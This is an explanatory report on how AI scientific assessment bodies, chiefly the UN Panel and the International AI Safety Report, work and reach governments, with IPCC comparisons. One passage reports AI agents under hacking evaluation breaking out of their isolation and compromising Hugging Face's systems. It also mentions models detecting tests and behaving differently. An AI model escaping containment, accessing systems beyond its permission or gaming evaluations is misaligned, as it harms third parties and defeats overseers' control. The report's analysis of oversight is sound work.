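# The role of scientific assessment in international AI governance bodies

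## Scientific assessments of AI and the bodies that produce them

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts review the existing research on a question and state what researchers know, what they dispute and what remains unknown. Governments commission assessments when a decision depends on research that is too extensive and contested for officials to review themselves. The best-known assessments cover climate change. Since 2023 governments have also arranged for assessments of artificial intelligence (AI), which cover what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and how well people can control them. The main ones are the reports of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report).

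### The IPCC, the Panel and the Safety Report

The usual model for an AI assessment body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. The IPCC assesses published climate research rather than running its own experiments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. The IPCC aims to be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, meaning that it informs governments' choices without telling them which to make. Both AI bodies have adopted that aim, but not the IPCC's practice of having government delegates approve key texts line by line.

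The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a standing body within the UN. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups and serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their countries. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the Panel. Its Preliminary Report of July 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) covers topics from chip supply and jobs to health care, deepfakes and child safety, but not military AI, which the General Assembly excluded from the Panel's remit. The members wrote the report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They also publish shorter thematic briefs when a pressing issue comes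 up.

The Safety Report is older than the Panel and narrower in scope. The UK government commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and its secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs it too. More than 30 people write the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts who comment on the draft. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. For the second edition the team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the Panel's work. The team issues "Key Updates" between editions because the field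 moves too fast for an annual report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

Besides Bengio, the Panel and the Safety Report share Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who are Panel members and senior advisers to the Report. The Panel also cites the Safety Report as evidence for some of its statements, including the finding that assurance of AI safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two gives governments weaker confirmation than agreement between fully independent bodies would.

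### Where the idea came from

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups of researchers proposed something like an IPCC for AI. Ho, Bengio and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities called their version a Commission on Frontier AI. Experts disagreed sharply about what advanced AI would do, and the team expected the disagreement to get worse as AI's effects multiplied. They argued that some dangers might call for international action before anyone had seen them happen. States could hardly prepare together without a common account of where the technology was going, so an internationally representative group of experts should try to write one.

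The researchers who proposed an international commission on AI had serious doubts about it. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin, whereas the IPCC's authors can rely on a robust discipline when politicians put pressure on them. The researchers thought a commission with broad political membership might fail to build a scientific consensus, and that the pace of AI might call for nimbler, less official expert panels instead.

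Governments have created both the Safety Report and a UN scientific panel on AI. The report came out of the Bletchley summit, and one government could commission and staff it without a vote of all the others. The UN took longer. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a group of technologists and academics to advise on how the world should govern AI. Their ideas included an international scientific panel, Lennon reports in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*. The group published its proposals in *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. That same month, UN member states promised to create the panel when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dates its founding to General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. Its members first published 18 months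 after the first Safety Report.

### The technology under assessment

Both bodies write mainly about general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing images. A model is the trained core, and a system is the model plus the software and tools around it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier had already become outdated and widely available. This complicates drafting rules or reports about "frontier" systems.

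Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips multiplied by running time. Training a frontier model takes so much compute that only a few companies can afford it. The hardware is also concentrated. According to figures the Panel cites, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Most governments therefore depend on assessments of systems that nobody in their own country could build or fully inspect.

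An AI agent plans and uses tools to pursue a goal with little human direction. A chatbot answers a question about a software bug, whereas an agent can open the files, run the program, change the code and test the result. Agents have improved quickly. The Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubled every four to seven months. Human control is also a greater concern with agents than with chatbots, since an agent's mistake may be an action that someone has to undo.

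An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, it might measure whether a model can find a flaw in a program, or whether it breaks a rule to get a better score. The simplest kind is a benchmark, which is a fixed, scored set of tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, the best models rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% by the first half of 2026. At that level, the test can hardly distinguish between the best models. The answers may also have been in a model's training data, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. The companies under evaluation also design most of the safety tests, and according to the Panel, government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Assessors who rely on published evaluations face all of these weaknesses.

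### What makes a report an assessment

The General Assembly asked the Panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Bengio and colleagues describe the Safety Report in nearly the same words. Assessors judge how far the available studies, taken together, support a conclusion, whereas researchers conducting a new study run an experiment or collect data to measure something new.

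Regulatory tests, technical standards and advocacy statements may all rest on excellent science, but they differ from an assessment in their purpose. A regulator's test applies a legal requirement to one product, and failure has consequences for the company that sells it. A technical standard, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, specifies how to build or test something. An advocacy statement argues for a course of action, and its signatories are self-selected. Ho and colleagues divided such jobs among several possible institutions. The commission would build consensus on opportunities and risks, a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and an AI Safety Project would carry out research.

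A case from the summer of 2026 tests the definition. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on hacking tasks bypassed the barriers meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and gave preliminary answers to seven set questions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI fixed the range of dates and could redact non-public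 information.

The result is a study, although it looks much like an assessment. Outside experts wrote it, were candid about its limits, and had no power to order anyone to do anything. But there was no existing literature on those transcripts to weigh, so the investigators produced the first outside evidence of what the agents had done, which other people could then assess.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did so within four weeks, publishing the thematic brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September. The brief draws on METR's investigation, disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, and wider research on how training can give agents unintended goals. It presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and makes no recommendations. This meets the definition, though the Panel had very few documents to synthesise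 on the incident itself. The brief covers events from May to July, including misbehaviour during training and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Both of these were outside the scope of METR's investigation, and the Panel seems to have had little beyond the companies' own accounts of them.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had picked this incident for its first brief, and objected that its members treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical fault in the models. The second complaint is only partly fair. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" before turning to what it considered the graver concern,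 how developers train agents. The first complaint is harder to answer, because somebody has to choose which question the experts will review, and reviewing existing research cannot settle that choice.

### From research to decision

Assessment is the second of four stages, after research and before deliberation and decision. University scientists, company laboratories, government institutes and evaluators such as METR do the research. The Panel and the Safety Report team assess it. Government delegations then deliberate at the UN's yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) and at summits such as the one India hosted in February 2026, where the organisers planned to showcase the second Safety Report. National governments, legislatures and regulators make the decisions, or states make them together through a treaty. Guterres distinguished assessment from the later stages when he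 launched the Panel's report, saying "What we do with it is now up to all of us" (UN News, 2026). He then told governments not to wait, which he may do as Secretary-General but the Panel may not, because it is non-prescriptive.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and the first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, so delegations had five days to read the report. The next annual report is to inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue can also influence the Panel, which has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and to accept new tasks from member states. The Panel's list of evidence gaps, in turn, gives researchers an idea of what to study next.

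Companies complicate this picture because they hold much of the evidence that researchers need and make many of the most important decisions. The Panel notes that private firms often choose the training data, the safeguards and when to release a model. A developer may settle a matter by releasing a product while governments are still discussing the risk at the Dialogue.

Experts and governments want different things from the scientific assessments that inform policy deliberations. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes this conflict in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities if they are to base policy on them, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Oweke cites climate change and biodiversity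 as evidence that institutions can balance these needs, and warns that institutions that lose this balance also lose their authority.

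## How the UN Panel's findings reach governments

Governments decided in advance how the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would report to them. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, sets out the steps, and governments adopted it by consensus. Under the resolution, the Panel reports to several audiences, none of which has to act on its findings.

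### The steps in resolution 79/325

The Panel writes one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. It must present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but briefs have no guaranteed slot there. When the Panel published its brief on AI agents in September 2026, the next Dialogue was more than seven months away.

The Panel's Co-Chairs can also brief the full General Assembly up to twice a year, with no vote afterward. These sessions are partly for the Panel to listen, since the Assembly described their purpose as "to hear views".

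The Dialogue lasts at most two days, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside an already scheduled UN conference. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. The President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as Co-Chairs of each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and afterwards draft a summary, which no state has to endorse because it is the Co-Chairs' own account.

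States only start negotiating a text around the second Dialogue, in 2027. The Co-Chairs of that meeting must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The Assembly told them to take into account the summaries of previous Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders, but did not list the Panel's reports among these inputs. If the Co-Chairs of an earlier Dialogue leave a finding out of their summary, it therefore has no guaranteed way into the text.

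The common understandings then feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The first Panel members' terms run until early 2029, so the Assembly could change or end the Panel's mandate while they are still serving. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report that participants in a July policy forum thought the Dialogue was less secure than the Panel, with a mandate to meet only once more. However, the resolution makes the Dialogue annual, although it fixes the venue only for 2026 and 2027.

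None of these steps binds a state. The Panel may not prescribe policy, the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and the common understandings are "an input" to further talks. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only recommend policies to its members. It can decide how the UN's own bodies operate, so the strongest decision it can make at the end of the process is about the Panel itself.

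The Assembly also encouraged UN agencies to consider the Panel's work when they help countries build AI capacity, meaning the skills, institutions and infrastructure to use and govern AI. This is optional too, but the agencies already have staff and programmes. At the Geneva Dialogue, a UNESCO official counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN entities. The UN has nothing on that scale for testing frontier models, so it has no obvious department to act on a finding about weak tests.

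The resolution confines both the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". The Panel took this to exclude autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in military contexts. It can report that a civilian AI agent ignores instructions, but not that the same model does so inside a weapons system. When he opened the Geneva meeting, Guterres said that AI "does not respect that line", because the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. He called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, a subject the Dialogue could not take up.

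### The first run: June and July 2026

The Panel's Co-Chairs, Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, gave the General Assembly their first update on 19 June 2026, twelve days before they published anything. According to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a transcript of the session, they described how the members had organised the work and asked for money to meet in person again. Delegations had three minutes each to respond, or five if they spoke for a group. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) called the drafting process "highly impressive". Delegates could comment on the process and the choice of themes but not on the findings, which they had not seen. Their comments could hardly have changed the report so close to publication.

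The Preliminary Report came out on 1 July. Its findings fall into seven domains, each with its own working group. Two groups examined the technology itself and its uses in fields such as medicine, education and farming. The other five covered the economy, security and environmental effects, rights and democratic life, culture and children's safety, and how institutions govern AI.

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that current safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. The Panel's release page offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. Officials who work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish therefore had only the much shorter summary to prepare from.

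The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also lists areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- **Productivity.** AI speeds up some individual tasks, but researchers do not know whether these gains will add up to growth across an economy. Forecasts differ widely because they assume different rates of adoption and different amounts of new work.
- **Jobs.** The evidence does not show a clear overall effect. Loreto Bravo, who presented the economic findings in Geneva, cited signs of a relative fall in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations, and Danish evidence of almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.
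- **Chemical and biological misuse.** AI is lowering the expertise someone needs to make a dangerous biological agent. How far this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic remains poorly understood.
- **Environment.** Nobody has a standard way to measure and report AI's energy use, water use, emissions and waste over its whole life cycle.
- **Supply chain.** AI depends on mining, chip manufacturing, data work and hardware disposal in many countries, and researchers need to learn more about the full impact.
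- **Governance instruments.** The Panel counted more than 40 types, including laws, standards and voluntary commitments, but found little evidence of how well they work.
- **Effects on society.** Studies capture snapshots, such as documented harms to individuals, but not how these accumulate into changes in public trust or civic life.

The gap on governance instruments is a particular problem because the report goes to a meeting about governance. A minister who accepts that existing safeguards are inadequate will find little evidence in it about which rules to adopt instead.

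The Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. Guterres summarized the report in three warnings about the speed of AI, the concentration of power over it and the persuasiveness of AI-generated falsehoods. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, the transcript of the opening plenary, records that he then added his own policy proposals. These were the quickest to follow from the report, and included common baselines for frontier systems and a child safety pledge. Under the pledge, companies would not release a system that children can reach without child-specific testing and independent oversight.

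Bengio told delegates that the report contained no specific policy recommendations and that making policy would be "your role to play". Ressa asked them not to wait for certainty that would arrive too late. After seven colleagues had summarised the findings, the Panel handed over the report and the meeting moved on to national statements without taking questions. Most speakers had three minutes before their microphones switched off automatically.

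Before the meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed organising the Dialogue around a sequenced roadmap that would turn priorities into practical designs. The Geneva programme had some room for detailed work. According to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the Dialogue took up the Panel's findings in four thematic clusters. These covered AI's opportunities and implications, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. The United Nations said in its programme note for the first cluster that it hoped the discussion would produce "possible priority actions" for the Co-Chairs' summary.

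### What governments took from the report

The Panel's finding about capacity reached the Co-Chairs' summary almost intact. In its report, the Panel warns that access to AI tools alone does not bring equal benefits, because countries also need data, skills and institutions. Bravo repeated the point on the first day. On the second, the minister from the Maldives described the AI divide as one "in people and skills, not only in access to tools". Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian Co-Chair, made the same distinction in his closing speech, which appears in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The Co-Chairs then wrote in the first of their summary's four "areas of emerging convergence" that AI holds promise provided that "capacity, not access alone, is built". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the summary.

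The Panel's warning about control had less effect. The Panel reported that people lack reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control, and Bengio told the plenary that no known technique guarantees that AI will follow human instructions. Some governments shared the concern. Thailand's minister asked whether countries could embrace AI "while remaining in control". Tammsaar acknowledged in closing that capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to verify and govern them, and said of the Panel's plea for early action, "We have heard them." But the four areas of convergence were capacity, persistent divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. They did not include control of AI agents, tests of frontier models or AI-assisted cyberattacks.

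States did discuss safety. According to Tammsaar, the cluster on safe and trustworthy AI covered a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards. But the Co-Chairs were looking for points on which governments seemed to be moving closer, and states can discuss a subject at length without doing so. Still, the 2027 negotiators have to take the summary into account, and its points of convergence are the easiest place to start.

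Governments' preferences before the report came out probably explain much of this. The organisers had held six months of consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Indonesia's minister described the governments' priority in Geneva as "capacity before compliance". The success of the capacity finding is weak evidence that the Panel persuaded anyone, because the finding gave governments a scientific argument for something they already wanted.

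Some participants in the July forum thought the report had more influence than this, because it had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. The report may well have widened the range of topics governments were willing to discuss without yet changing what they could agree on.

Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers came to Geneva for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States, which has most of the computing power behind frontier AI, took part only at working level. Its representative, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

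Civil society groups compiled their own account of the meeting, presented in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, and listed points they believed the Co-Chairs' summary should recognize. One was that AI systems may reinforce existing inequalities within and between countries.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the Co-Chairs as Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, whom the Assembly's President appointed in October 2026. They will have the Panel's first full annual report and will be responsible for getting governments to agree on the common understandings.

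### How other assessments reach decision-makers

The International AI Safety Report has no equivalent of resolution 79/325 and is written mainly for a series of AI summits, each with a different host that sets its own agenda. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and the two full editions came out before the Paris summit of February 2025 and the New Delhi summit a year later. The summit's name changed from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which suggests that safety became less central to the meetings. Over the same period, the report focused more closely on safety.

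Summit declarations are voluntary, and governments that support the scientific work may still decline to sign them. The United Kingdom commissioned the Safety Report but did not sign the Paris declaration, and neither did the United States. The Panel describes summits and similar venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggests that a UN platform could host a more continuous discussion. An advantage of summits over the Dialogue is that a host can invite a few developers and press them for promises. In Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models.

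The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that advises on general-purpose AI and can set off a legal process. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

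After receiving an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model, though it does not have to act. If the evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply. An alert thus goes to an authority with power over the company that makes the model, whereas the UN Panel describes the whole field to 193 states, most of which have no frontier developer to regulate. The EU's approach involves a narrower task, however, because an alert reports a suspicion about one model and does not weigh a body of research as a scientific assessment does.

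The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, links general assessments to binding rules. Its parties must review their controls at least every four years, based on available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and must convene expert panels at least a year before each review. They can then adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. Adjustments bind every party, including those that voted against them.

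The parties used this procedure almost at once. In 1987 they had agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. The first expert panels reported in 1989 that atmospheric chlorine would keep rising even if every country complied. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for developed countries.

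Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, so the panels were not the only cause. The parties also had a limit they could tighten when the scientific findings worsened. AI has no comparable treaty. When the UN Panel reports that safeguards are falling behind, governments have no agreed limit to tighten, and they would first have to negotiate what to limit and who would check compliance.

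### Whether AI assessments have changed any decisions

Good evidence that an assessment had influence would be a later decision that the decision-makers attributed to it and that differed from what they already intended to do. The Montreal Protocol's London adjustments come close to this standard. It is hard to find a law, budget or licensing decision on AI that a government attributes to either the Panel's report or the Safety Report.

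The public praise in Geneva does not meet this standard. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, called the Panel's report useful and predicted that it would help leaders "to make the right choices". The European Union's representative claimed an effect only on the discussion, saying the findings had "already made a contribution to this dialogue". Germany's digital minister announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, which would help fill one of the gaps the Panel identified. But the report had come out only six days earlier, too recently to have prompted plans for a new institute. The minister credited earlier work by the OECD, UNESCO and ITU as foundations for the discussion and did not mention the Panel.

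The promises that companies made in Seoul also came within days of the interim Safety Report, but governments and companies must have been negotiating them before it appeared. The report may have helped make the promises seem reasonable, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that.

There is better evidence that assessments affect which subjects governments discuss, which matters because officials rarely regulate a risk that nobody has raised with them. Participants in the July forum saw international meetings converging on a common set of AI risks, including disruption to jobs, biosecurity and threats to individual autonomy, and partly credited the Panel and the Safety Report. Their accounts are anonymous and based on impressions, and the two reports share a chair and some evidence.

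The 2027 consultations will be a fairer test of the Panel's influence on governments than Geneva was. Governments will have had the Preliminary Report for ten months rather than five days, and they will have to agree on a text. If their priorities include human control of AI agents or tests of frontier systems, they will have gone beyond the priorities they ranked first before the Panel reported.

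## How assessment bodies agree on a finding

The negotiators who meet in 2027 will have a report whose findings the Panel's members agreed among themselves. Climate negotiators get IPCC summaries, which delegates of the IPCC's member governments review sentence by sentence with the scientists who wrote them before publication. The delegates can hold up any sentence they dislike. A team of writers produces the Safety Report, and their Chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. A minister may take a finding from any of the three as "what the experts think", so it helps to know which experts had to agree, and to what.

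### Consensus, unanimity and majority

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence that accumulates over time. (NeurIPS is a large annual conference for AI research.) A committee can describe such a consensus well or badly, but it cannot create one by voting.

Committees also use "consensus" to mean a way of making decisions, in which they discuss a text until nobody objects strongly enough to block it. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that founded the Panel this way.

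Consensus is less strict than unanimity, which requires every member to endorse the statement. A member who joins a consensus may have doubts about a sentence but let it pass, perhaps because it is close enough to the truth or because a colleague conceded another point. A majority view requires less agreement than consensus. On a panel of 40, a bare majority is 21 members, and the other 19 could think the statement false.

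Consensus within a committee can differ from consensus in the field. Committee members may trade wording until they all accept a sentence that few other researchers would defend, or one member may block a sentence that nearly the whole field accepts. The IPCC has a rule for the second case. Its participants must make their best efforts to reach consensus on a report, and if they fail, the IPCC explains the differing views and records them on request.

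Experts can also reach consensus about how much they disagree. For example, experts who give very different odds of a disaster can all sign a statement that expert estimates vary widely.

### The same steps in three bodies

The three bodies divide the work between governments and scientists as follows.

| Step | IPCC | Safety Report | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the questions | Governments approve an outline that experts draft | Governments gave a broad mandate at Bletchley; the team settles the scope after consultation | The General Assembly set the mandate; members decide when a thematic brief is necessary |
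| Choosing the authors | A bureau of scientists picks them from nominations by governments and organisations | The Chair leads a team of over 30 writers; government nominees only advise | The General Assembly appoints 40 members from the Secretary-General's shortlist |
| Reviewing the drafts | Outside experts, then experts and governments together | Outside specialists, then government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Mainly the members themselves so far |
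| Approving the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The writing team, under the Chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Time taken | Six to seven years per cycle | About a year, with shorter updates in between | Three months for the Preliminary Report |

Governments take part at every stage of the IPCC's work. They choose advisers for the Safety Report. They choose the Panel's authors but then have no say over the text. Because nobody outside the Panel checks the result before publication, its critics mostly ask how its members decide.

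### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

An IPCC report consists of long technical chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers. Outside experts comment on a first draft of the chapters, and experts and governments comment on a second. The authors have to respond to the comments, and the IPCC publishes the comments and responses. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received 78,007 comments. Governments then accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

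Governments examine the summary much more closely, at a meeting that usually lasts a week or two. The chair puts a sentence on a screen and delegates propose changes. The report's authors attend to check whether each change matches the chapters, and they can refuse one that does not. If delegates still disagree strongly, a smaller group leaves to work out a wording and brings it back. Once nobody objects, the chair closes the sentence and moves to the next.

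After this process a government can hardly disown a finding in later negotiations, because its own delegates accepted every line. But a determined delegation can use the same procedure to delay a sentence or make it vaguer. Delegates can also remove material, as they did in 2014 with figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The authors' check catches false statements better than omissions, since a summary that leaves out a true finding can still match the chapters.

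### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty so that each term means the same thing in every chapter. One of their two scales, confidence, expresses how far they trust a finding. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use judgement, not a formula, to combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence.

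Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and each term stands for a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors usually give a likelihood only when they have high confidence in the evidence, because a probability based on two weak studies would look more reliable than it is.

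The 2021 report's finding on climate sensitivity uses both scales. Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The report gives a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. "Likely" means there is at least a 66% chance that the true value lies in that range. "High confidence" is a judgment about how well the evidence supports the range itself. Several kinds of evidence pointed to similar values, including the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and traces of ancient climates.

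The report also gave a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one, because researchers find it harder to rule out very high values than very low ones. A government planning for the worst case can see that the upper limit is less certain. It can also compare the estimate with the previous report, from 2013, which gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, so the evidence had narrowed the likely range by half in eight years.

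The Panel's members had no such vocabulary for their first report. They warn that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One reader could take "may" to mean a 1% chance and another a 40% chance, and neither would be misreading the sentence. In a critique published a week after the report, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) urged the Panel to adopt calibrated language for confidence and uncertainty.

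The likelihood scale would be harder to use for AI than for climate sensitivity. Climate researchers have estimated the same physical quantity for decades, while AI researchers often study models that companies have replaced by the time the results appear. The Panel could still use the confidence scale, which needs no numbers, and attach "limited evidence, low agreement" to a finding without knowing its probability.

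### How the Safety Report's writers settle a text

More experts have contributed to each successive edition of the Safety Report. The interim version of May 2024 took about six months and involved 75 experts (Bengio 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). Bommasani counts 96 for the first full edition of January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues report over 100 for the 2026 edition. Planning for that edition began in February 2025, the writers considered evidence published before December, and the report came out in February 2026. Between the full editions, the team published two key updates, one in October 2025 on capabilities and their implications for risk and one in November on safeguards and risk management.

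Specialists review early drafts of the sections on their subjects. A combined draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society organisations. The writers, chapter leads and Chair consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate". A government's nominee can therefore object to a sentence but cannot block it. The Chair has ultimate responsibility for the report, although under its disclaimer the text does not necessarily represent his own views.

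The team has no rule requiring agreement before it includes something. It aims to describe what experts agree on and, where they disagree, the different views. Bengio wrote in a foreword to the interim edition that the team had tried to handle disagreement "with intellectual honesty". The experts stated in the summary that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major", and they included a separate page at the back for differing views.

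The writers can also use work that hasn't been peer-reviewed. Bommasani explains that for the first full edition, they judged sources by their originality, their impact, and how openly the researchers treated their methods, limitations and opposing views. This lets the writers use a company's technical report within weeks of its release. It also makes the result depend more on who the writers are, because they do some of the filtering that journals do for the IPCC.

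The 2026 edition lists an advisory panel with nominees from 29 states, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The states include China, India, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The United States is not listed, although Saif Khan, an official of its Department of Commerce, sat on the panel for the interim version. The listed states have backed the report only in the limited sense of nominating an expert, and under its disclaimer the text need not represent the views of any government that supported it. China, for example, has not accepted the findings on loss of control in the way that an IPCC member accepts a line in a summary.

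### The Panel's "broad consensus"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls its Preliminary Report "a broad consensus" among its members and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", in which "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

A disclaimer like this is common in reports by large groups, and it is sensible, because forty people from computer science, law, medicine and child psychology will not agree on every sentence of a long document. But readers can't tell from it how many members support any particular finding. Suppose that a group of 40 writes a report with 40 findings, and each member rejects a different one. Every finding then has 39 supporters, although nobody endorses the whole report. Now suppose that 15 members reject the same finding, on loss of control, and accept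 the other 39. The disclaimer would be accurate in both cases, but a government should treat the finding on loss of control very differently in each.

The Panel has not published a threshold for consensus, an omission that goes back to the resolution that created it. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that governments did not settle who would define the Panel's rules of procedure. Unable to agree on detailed principles, they adopted a vague text out of political expediency. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides such matters, including how the experts prepare reports, make decisions and handle conflicts of interest.

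Some campaigners foresaw the problem. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) called the first draft of the resolution "too vague and open to discretionary interpretation". ARTICLE 19 is a human rights organisation that works on freedom of expression. The signatories also thought the draft gave governments too large a role in choosing the Panel, so they would probably not have welcomed an IPCC-style plenary as the solution.

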